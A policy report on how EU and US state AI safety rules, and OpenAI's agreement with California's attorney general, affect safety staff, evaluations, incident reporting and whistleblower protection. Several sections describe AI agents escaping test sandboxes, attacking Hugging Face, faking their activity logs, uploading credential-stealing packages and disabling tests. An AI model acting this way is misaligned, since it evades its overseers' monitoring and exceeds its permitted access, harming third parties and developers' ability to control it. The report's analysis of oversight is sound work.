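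The company does not need outsiders if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable older one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, except for minor gains that add no material risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A new flagship that is much better at hacking than its predecessor should not qualify for the exception on cyber risk. The exception suits smaller and cheaper models, particularly because any model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the comparison unless there are reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

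A company may also proceed without outside evaluators if it fails to find anyone qualified. But it must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. If it holds such a call and then gives the chosen evaluator another 20 business days with the model, it has to begin at least eight weeks before release. A safety lead who knows this can put the search on the release schedule before anyone is under pressure to ship.

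Outside evaluators can strengthen an internal team, because an executive will find it harder to dismiss a warning that two groups have given independently. The Code requires external evaluations in addition to internal ones, so a favourable outside report does not justify cutting a company's own tests. After release, a signatory must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow its disclosure rules, and it can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

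### The model report

The evidence goes into the confidential model report for the AI Office. The Code doesn't specify who writes each part.

1. The company sets its standard for acceptable risk. In its framework it defines measurable tiers of model capability for each of the Code's four specified risks, and explains how its use of them keeps the risk acceptable.
2. Evaluators supply the test results. The report must contain all results relevant to the model's systemic risks, explain how the team ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
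3. Executives decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as weak tests or safeguards that users can bypass. If it isn't acceptable, the company must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before it proceeds.
4. Somebody writes the justification. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that untrue. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.
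5. The company approves the report and gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires.
6. The company updates the report if something materially undermines the justification. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the update must be complete before the company releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

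A company may deliver the report, including the evaluators' detailed results, up to 15 business days after launch if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

The justification can act as a check on release. Suppose the chief executive wants to launch on Thursday and the cyber evaluation is half finished. The employee who writes the justification has to explain in detail why the cyber risk is acceptable, but the evaluators have told her in writing that they don't know yet whether it is. She could rely on an older model's scores, or argue that the safeguards would hold whatever the model can do, but an expert at the AI Office may read either argument. Letting the evaluators finish may be easier, especially if they need days rather than months.

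The report also has to describe the access and other resources that the company gave its internal evaluators and any external ones. External evaluators may also give their own account directly to the AI Office. If the cyber team got six business days, the company has to disclose roughly that figure to a regulator that knows the Code recommends 20. This requirement is probably the most useful one in the Code for a safety team, because an evaluator who asks for more time in March can remind her manager what the company will have to report in April.

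None of this gives an employee a veto. The company sets its own standard of acceptable risk, judges its own model against it and approves its own report. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the release, and may receive the report on launch day. It can ask for more information, but by then the public may already be using the model. The Code doesn't require a safety employee to write or sign the justification, and doesn't expressly require the company to record any disagreement from safety staff. An executive can follow the procedure by listening to every objection and still finding the risk acceptable.

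OpenAI promises much the same justification in its Frontier Governance Framework. That framework also binds the company under SB 53, so part of this duty applies to OpenAI in California too.

### How much is "appropriate"?

The words "appropriate" and "adequate" arguably allow almost anything. For example, the Code gives no way to choose between the 3% of computing power that Shlegeris imagined for his ten employees and Shah's 0.3%. Under the Code, scrutiny should also be proportionate to the risk. A company that believes its models are fairly safe can therefore conclude that it needs only a small safety team, which may be too small to discover that the belief is wrong.

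The best reply comes from the Code's own definitions, where Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A budget therefore has to be enough for that purpose, and a competitor spending as little doesn't make it appropriate. They add that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, and that companies should interpret every measure in light of its purpose.

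The glossary doesn't define "adequate", but the rest of Appendix 3 gives evaluators a way to measure it. Their tests must be valid and reproducible, and must minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities. If a test needs five runs and the team had resources for only one, those resources were inadequate, and the team can show this without persuading anyone that catastrophe is likely. An evaluator therefore has a stronger claim to what a particular test needs than to more computing power in general.

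This reply works much less well for other safety staff. A researcher who watches for sabotage by models that the company uses internally can't cite a recommended number of days or a list of required access, and the model report doesn't have to disclose her budget. She can only cite the general duty on resources and argue about its purpose. If a company complies grudgingly, the Code may well shift money towards tests before release and leave work like hers as short of resources as before.

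The Code's legal status is another weakness. A signatory that gives its evaluators only six days weakens its evidence that it complies with the AI Act, but the Act itself doesn't specify days or computing budgets in its duties on systemic risk. To impose a fine, the Commission would probably have to find that the company had failed in its duty under the Act to evaluate its models or to assess and reduce systemic risk. An evaluator who had six days can make a good case for that if her tests proved unreliable, but a weaker one if they were merely rushed.

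### California and New York require less

The American laws contain nothing like Commitment 8. SB 53 leaves governance practices to the company, and METR lists only one specific internal arrangement under it, the channel for reporting concerns.

New York's original RAISE Act required a developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to a summary in the National Law Review. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed amendments that replaced that version, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the amended text published by the New York State Senate, the governance clause only requires a framework to describe how the developer is "instituting internal governance practices". Another clause requires a large developer to name three contacts to receive inquiries from officials, but they need not be senior or work on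 safety.

Some guides to the law are out of date. Global Relay, a compliance publisher, still lists a duty to select a senior person. A safety lead who relied on that summary could cite a requirement that the legislature had removed and fail to persuade the general counsel.

Lawyers' advice may fill part of the gap. A compliance guide that the National Law Review published in late 2026 recommends that developers assign an owner to each commitment in their framework and keep evidence of how assessments informed decisions. A company is free to ignore this advice, but if its lawyers take it, a safety lead can volunteer to own the testing commitments and ask that the framework require her review before every release. Once the company has published that requirement, releasing a model without her review breaks the law in all three states when their framework duties apply.

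### OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general

The supervision of charities gives OpenAI obligations that go beyond any of these laws. The company began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a for-profit public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. The California Attorney General, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object, on the conditions set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

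The agreement preserves the Safety and Security Committee on the nonprofit's board, which oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. A contract must give the committee an effective approval right over the corporation's actions in those areas. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It can stop a model because it is worried, without having to show that some clause of a framework applies, which avoids the kind of argument that followed GPT-5.3-Codex.

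When deciding on safety and security, the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule binds the corporation's board on these subjects. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the corporation, but he may attend its board meetings and he receives the safety information that its directors receive. The agreement doesn't entitle him to information that the directors don't receive. It also gives safety staff no right to approach the committee, so the committee might never learn of a warning that staff give to an executive.

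The resource clause is stronger than the one in the Code. The corporation must provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the employees, models and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Under the Code, the company that pays for a resource is also the first to judge whether it is appropriate. With the nonprofit board's backing, the committee could borrow the corporation's evaluators to test a model.

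Only the attorney general and the OpenAI nonprofit are parties to the agreement, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general can therefore sue over a broken promise, but an employee appears to have no right to do so. The agreement sets no fines, but it gives the attorney general's office quarterly meetings with the corporation's senior managers and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It ends only if both sides consent in writing, and OpenAI can't quietly rewrite it as it could a voluntary policy. Because its terms rest on charity law, they might also survive a federal law that displaced state AI rules.

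The committee's independence is less secure than its powers. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that when the deal became public, OpenAI did not answer a request for details about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence. By September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The agreement and the parallel terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) both give OpenAI a year to add a second director who serves only the nonprofit. With less than two months left, OpenAI had not named one.

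The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. This is unusually direct evidence of leverage over release dates, although the leverage belongs to the committee rather than the staff. Kolter is describing a committee he leads, and it isn't public when the delays happened or whether a safety employee's concern prompted them. The committee already had a right of approval before the agreement, so the agreement may have preserved this leverage rather than created it.

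Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff to help its part-time members. OpenAI has also not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval. Models had been escaping their test environments before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone had told the committee. The attack happened during internal testing, so the power to halt a release would not have prevented it, but the power to require safeguards might have if the committee had known they were needed.

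## Incident reports, risk summaries and protected channels for concerns

Like OpenAI's safety committee, regulators depend on companies to tell them what the models have done. The laws try to get this information through incident reports, risk summaries and protected channels for concerns. These could help safety staff because a manager finds it harder to suppress a finding that a director or regulator also has, and because a company has to pay someone to find out what its models did before it can report it.

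### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
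- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Only the deception category covers an event that has hurt nobody. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to tell California only if the theft led to an injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that legislators, responding to opponents, had narrowed some categories from earlier drafts to cover only incidents that result in harm.

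LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, even if no one is injured.

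| Regime | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident (for 24 hours, the imminent risk) | Office of Emergency Services; the 24-hour notice goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | When the developer determines that an incident happened, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notice as in California |
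| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | METR's summary does not specify | State emergency management agency and Attorney General; 24-hour notice as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | When the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office |

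A company could argue that California's reporting period starts only when its lawyers conclude that an event qualifies. New York leaves less room for this argument because its 72-hour period also starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to Infobae (2026), which cites the official page of DIGIT, the office that will run the RAISE Act. The 24-hour notice does not replace the 72-hour report. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act itself sets no number of days, so Meta, which has not signed the Code, has no fixed deadline under it.

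The contents of the reports differ even more than the deadlines. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more may amend the report but doesn't have to. Under the Code, according to METR, a signatory must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and list corrective measures. It must also send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A safety team that wants time to investigate can therefore make a good argument from the Code, but the California form gives it almost no basis for one.

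### From a log entry to a filed report

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer is testing a coding model. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, one of the agents connects to a server it should not be able to access.

No one will notice this unless the company records the agents' network traffic and has a monitor that checks it. The monitor alerts an on-call engineer, who stops the run and copies the logs to a place the agents can't alter. By the afternoon, an investigator from the safety team has identified the model and found that the agent broke into another company's database. At 6 p.m. on Sunday, he discovers that the agent also deleted lines from its activity log.

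The deleted lines change the company's legal position because they look like an attempt to deceive its monitoring. If the behaviour also suggests a material increase in catastrophic risk, the company now knows enough to believe that a critical safety incident has happened, and it must report the incident to New York by 6 p.m. on Wednesday. If the model is on the European market, the Code's five-day period for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach probably began on Saturday. The company therefore needs to hold a triage meeting quickly with the investigator, a lawyer who knows the definitions and someone who can judge what the behaviour implies about catastrophic risk, who will usually have to be a member of the safety staff.

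Somebody must then approve the report. SB 53 doesn't say who, so the company has to choose an approver in advance, along with a deputy in case that person is unreachable. Recording any decision not to report would also be sensible. A safety lead could ask for the record to include the investigator's written opinion, so that an executive who wanted to stay silent would have to overrule it in writing.

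A company has to build a monitor, hire weekend cover and agree who signs before an escape happens, because it can't do all this in the 72 hours afterward. This gives the safety lead a reason to ask for the money now. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives similar advice about high-risk AI systems, which the AI Act regulates separately from general-purpose models. Because the deadlines for high-risk systems are short, the firm advises companies to set up monitoring, response protocols and measures to preserve evidence.

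A weakness in this argument is that the deadlines start only when the company knows of an incident, so a company that monitors nothing can overlook one without missing a deadline. LawAI recommends that California add a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. Until then, a framework that promises a review of every alert within a day would partly address the problem, because cancelling the weekend shift would breach the framework even if nothing escaped.

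The narrow definition of a reportable incident is probably the bigger problem. Suppose the monitor produced 40 alerts last year, none involving an injury or clear deception. The manager can point out that the company would not have had to report any of them, and that she could learn about deaths from the newspapers, so the reporting duty is no reason to keep paying for the shift.

### The Hugging Face attack

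In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, to a sandbox without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them pass the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

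KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible and connected the attack to a test it had run.

California did not require a report on the attack. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied.

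Arnold and Llerena had examined that category in July and found every part of it uncertain. They thought the evaluation exception might not protect OpenAI, because the company had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to see whether models would deceive it. They were less sure about deception, since nobody had yet reported whether the agents tried to hide their actions. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk seemed hardest to meet, because the attack did limited damage and most improvements in capability add some risk.

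Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. In late August, after Snow's testimony, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. It is hard to see why an agent would do that except to mislead whoever reads them. A safety researcher could also argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction are evidence of increased catastrophic risk, since SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe. But a lawyer who preferred not to report could answer that this attack was very far from killing 50 people, a view the state's own official had shared. LawAI adds another possible reason not to report. The definition covers only frontier models, and public data doesn't show whether the unreleased model used more than 10^26 operations in training.

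New York and Illinois would have used the same definition with a shorter deadline, but their reporting duties had not begun. Events like this one may be common. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California's November complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

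OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, though LawAI finds that the Act's wording may not have required it. The Act's only relevant category is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". LawAI argues that this includes attacks by a model as well as on one, because the guidelines' examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, but the Commission is the only enforcer, and the guidelines set out how it will read the law.

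It was also unclear whether the Act applied to the unreleased model, which was mainly responsible for the attack, because the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural trigger for a report, which would then have to cover the unreleased model too. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident. LawAI gives no date for the report, so it is unclear whether the report met the Code's five-day limit.

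In May, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a registry of Ruby software packages, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. It has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that the uncertain definition of an incident partly explains these gaps.

In November 2026, the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, including how many had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed reports but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She added that companies sometimes don't know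 what their own agents are doing. Reporting deadlines can't fix that, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

### Proposals to require monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It used "serious incidents" to mean conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models circumventing controls inside the company.

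A monitoring duty would help a safety team more than a reporting deadline would. A manager who wanted to cancel the weekend monitoring shift could no longer argue that last year's alerts were not reportable, because the law would require the monitoring itself. But the proposed duty is narrow, and would not require monitors to look for an agent that quietly sabotaged its developer's research without touching anyone else's systems. The proposal also does not specify how many people should watch or how quickly someone must read an alert.

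In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend broader reporting, including of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, included expanded incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They do not change current duties unless the state acts on them.

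LawAI's own proposal would require developers to report several kinds of events even if they cause no harm, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack. Developers would also have to report near misses. These categories would help safety staff because an investigator can usually tell from logs whether a model got past a control. She would not first have to persuade a lawyer that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is partly a matter of opinion. The proposal would also require developers to keep evidence for five years and let the state compel them to hand over records, so an executive would have more reason to expect questions about what the investigator found.

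### Summaries of risk from internal use

A developer may use its most capable models internally for months before anyone outside the company can. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and notifies the office in writing. Infobae reports that New York will also require summaries every three months, and METR's comparison lists essentially the same duty for Illinois.

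These summaries could help the researcher who watches for sabotage by internally used models, whom the Code does little to help. Suppose she finds that coding agents have been disabling tests that slow them down, and she writes an assessment of the risk. Her manager thinks the problem can wait until after the next launch. But the employee who compiles the quarterly summary must include the assessment, so the manager has to consider how the state will react to a known, unfixed problem. Omitting the assessment could be a violation, and describing the risk as negligible could breach the ban on misleading statements. The summary is also due every quarter, whether or not a release is near, so she has a regular date by which to ask for access or computing time.

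However, the word "any" lets the company avoid the problem by assessing less. As LawAI points out, SB 53 requires a developer to summarise only the assessments it chooses to make. The researcher's best protection is again the published framework. If the company promises a quarterly assessment there, it must carry it out and summarise it. OpenAI's framework protects her less because it covers such risks only "in some cases".

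The public will not see the summaries, and within the state government only officials who need to know may read them. Covered employees' reports are also confidential. The state may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities and appropriate state agencies, but LawAI notes that the law does not authorise sharing internal-use summaries. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' reports.

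Confidentiality may make the summaries franker, since lawyers have less reason to delete a worrying sentence if journalists can't obtain the document. It also removes the threat of public embarrassment, so the safety team's leverage depends on whether the officials who read the summary understand it and respond. SB 53 does not specifically give the Office of Emergency Services the power to require a technical investigation.

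The events before the Hugging Face attack show how little outsiders can check. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. A summary sent to the state at the end of June might have mentioned it, but only if somebody at OpenAI had assessed the risk, and the public cannot find out whether the summary did. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

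### Anonymous warnings that reach directors

An employee whose manager ignores a warning can report it through another channel. SB 53 requires every large developer to run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities present "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response.

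At least once a quarter, the company must also share these reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Of the provisions in the state laws, this one most clearly brings a safety employee's own words to the board. At OpenAI, those words might also reach the nonprofit's safety committee, whose chair receives the same safety information as the corporation's directors.

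The channel affects decisions mainly because directors can no longer say they did not know. An executive who rejects a request for more testing must consider that the board may later read both the request and the reply. But the directors don't have to act on what they read, and a quarterly update may reach them after a launch. If an evaluator files a report on Monday about a model due out on Thursday, the company can show it to the directors two months after the release and still comply with SB 53. Anonymity may also fail to protect the evaluator if only three people ran the test.

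### Who can speak up safely

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose jobs must involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety staff should qualify. This part of the law defines an incident slightly more broadly than the part on company reports does, because it includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage, so an engineer who protects weights from theft has a good claim to be covered.

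If the company punishes a covered employee, she only has to show that her protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to issue such an order, the court must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees. A manager who wants to remove a troublesome evaluator therefore has to expect the company's lawyers to ask for evidence of a legitimate reason.

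Critics say too few people have this protection. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments in September 2025 removed protection for contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and for advisers and board members. It concluded that insiders are protected only if the problem has already caused death or injury, or if they predict a catastrophe. It listed people who warn before harm occurs as "not protected". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise as a balance between protecting the public and companies' trade secrets.

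The law is less restrictive than this criticism suggests. It defines most kinds of critical safety incident as involving harm that has already happened, but it uses that definition to determine which employees are covered, not what they may report. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a *foreseeable* risk. She can therefore report before anyone is hurt, without proving that the catastrophe would happen.

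Employees outside safety roles also have some protection. SB 53 preserves their existing rights under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. METR reads this as protecting all California-based employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken SB 53 or any other state or federal statute. They may tell a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. For example, a product engineer could report that the company skipped a test its framework requires.

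The critics are right that gaps remain. A product engineer who sees a serious danger that breaks no law does not have SB 53's special protection, and contractors have lost the protection that the earlier draft gave them. Even a covered employee's danger report must concern a catastrophe on the scale the law sets. A vague framework further limits what most staff can safely report, because they will rarely have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken it.

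Covered employees in Illinois may also report to the state emergency management agency. A separate amendment to the Illinois Whistleblower Act protects anyone who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. METR notes that the amendment names no permitted recipient, so it may cover disclosures to the press. New York relies on its existing law, which, the Public Press reports, protects employees who reasonably believe that something poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That standard doesn't require a threat to 50 people or $1 billion in property, so an engineer in New York may be able to report dangers that an engineer in California could not.

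In Europe, an employee's protection from retaliation depends on her contract. According to METR, the EU Whistleblowing Directive gives enforceable rights to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, and signatories of the Code must inform workers of their whistleblower policy every year. A safety researcher in San Francisco could use the AI Office's online reporting tool to report that her evaluators got six days instead of 20. But the Code mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture, and SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include a European regulator. METR advises anyone considering a disclosure, even through an internal channel, to speak to a lawyer first.

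## Regulators, auditors and courts that check the company

A warning to a regulator helps a safety team only if the regulator can follow it up. If officials can question the company and penalise false answers, the company depends on the employees who know what happened.

A regulator might ask how many times an AI agent got out of its test environment last year. The general counsel and the head of product don't know, so the general counsel has to ask the people who run the monitors. She needs an accurate figure, because a wrong one could bring a fine or a second investigation. If the monitoring staff can't count the escapes because the company deleted half the logs to save money on storage, she now has her own reason to want the logs kept, something the safety lead may have already requested without success.

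Safety staff gain less leverage from a question that a lawyer can answer from the company's website, such as whether it has a safety framework. A company also has little need of its safety staff if it can refuse to answer with little consequence. Their leverage therefore depends largely on what each outside body can demand and whether its officials know what to ask. The advocacy group ARI (2025) objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the Californian law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

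### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission has the widest powers over model developers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it require a company's documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, and it can request access to the model and its source code to do so. It can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to a law firm's note published by Mondaq. The maximum fine for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation is the same as for breaking the rules themselves.

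The AI Office sent its first requests before the end of August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about it. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

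Lawyers disagree about the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while the note on Mondaq gives 29 August. 24 August is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and saw the process from their side, and 29 August was a Saturday.

It matters more whether companies had to reply. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and breaks the rules only if it gives a misleading answer. According to the note on Mondaq, such an arrangement exists for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, but requests about models are legally binding. The Act as adopted in 2024 supports that reading. Under Article 91, the company "shall supply the information requested", and there is no separate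 category for simple requests. Under Article 101, failure to comply with a request is a ground for a fine. A company could still argue that the title misled it, but few general counsels would want to risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on that untested argument.

Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. A legal department could not answer those in any detail without the company's safety staff.

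### The questions of November

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further, more pointed questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a press report about them. The first column below lists the subjects of the questions, and the other two are inferences about what an honest answer would require.

| What the Commission asked about | Who could answer | What the company needs to have |
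|---|---|---|
| How many incidents happened | Staff who watch the agents and investigate alerts | Complete logs and a consistent definition of an incident |
| Where they affected the EU | Investigators who traced what the agents reached | Records of the outside systems that each agent contacted |
| How the company has since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices | Safety and security leads | A dated list of changes, with evidence that they happened |
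| Reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor | Researchers who test whether the monitors still work | The same measurements on several successive models |

The requirement to describe what has changed probably helps a safety team most, because the company can still make improvements before it answers. An executive who has been putting off a more secure test environment since the summer, for example, can approve it now or tell regulators in Brussels that the company still hasn't built one four months after the Hugging Face attack. That gives him a reason to approve it even if the team hasn't convinced him that the next escape would be a catastrophe.

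The question about monitoring could help a smaller group, the researchers who measure whether a monitor still catches a more capable model. Their work takes computing time and produces nothing the company can sell, so it is easy to postpone. A researcher whose request for computing time has stalled can now point out that the Commission has asked for exactly this information and that the company can offer only impressions.

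The company's lawyers write its replies to the AI Office. According to a note on Mondaq, the office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates the AI systems under its direct supervision, which include systems that a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT seems to fit that description. The note mentions no such power over the models themselves, which the office examines through documents and evaluations. A safety investigator at the company who counted 40 escapes might therefore never learn that the company reported 12. She can ask to check the draft, and has a decent argument for it, because the note advises companies to review and verify their replies internally before submitting them.

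The Commission also has other ways to learn what to ask about. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. A complaint from one of those businesses can give the office grounds for a formal request. If a customer complains about a weakness that an evaluator reported internally a month earlier, the evaluator's manager will find her report harder to ignore.

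It remains unclear how far the Commission will go if the answers are poor. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they object that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. Until the AI Office can do this, a company may be tempted to concern itself only with how its answers read.

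### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI nonprofit and the corporation it controls over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* describes it as the first of its kind by an American state.

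Bonta had already opened a formal investigation. At the end of September he served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring compliance with California law across the AI industry.

In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The company had assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that it broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped,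 and that by its own account it learned of the attack from the victim.

He also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, though it admitted to more than 80 losses of control. He says it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

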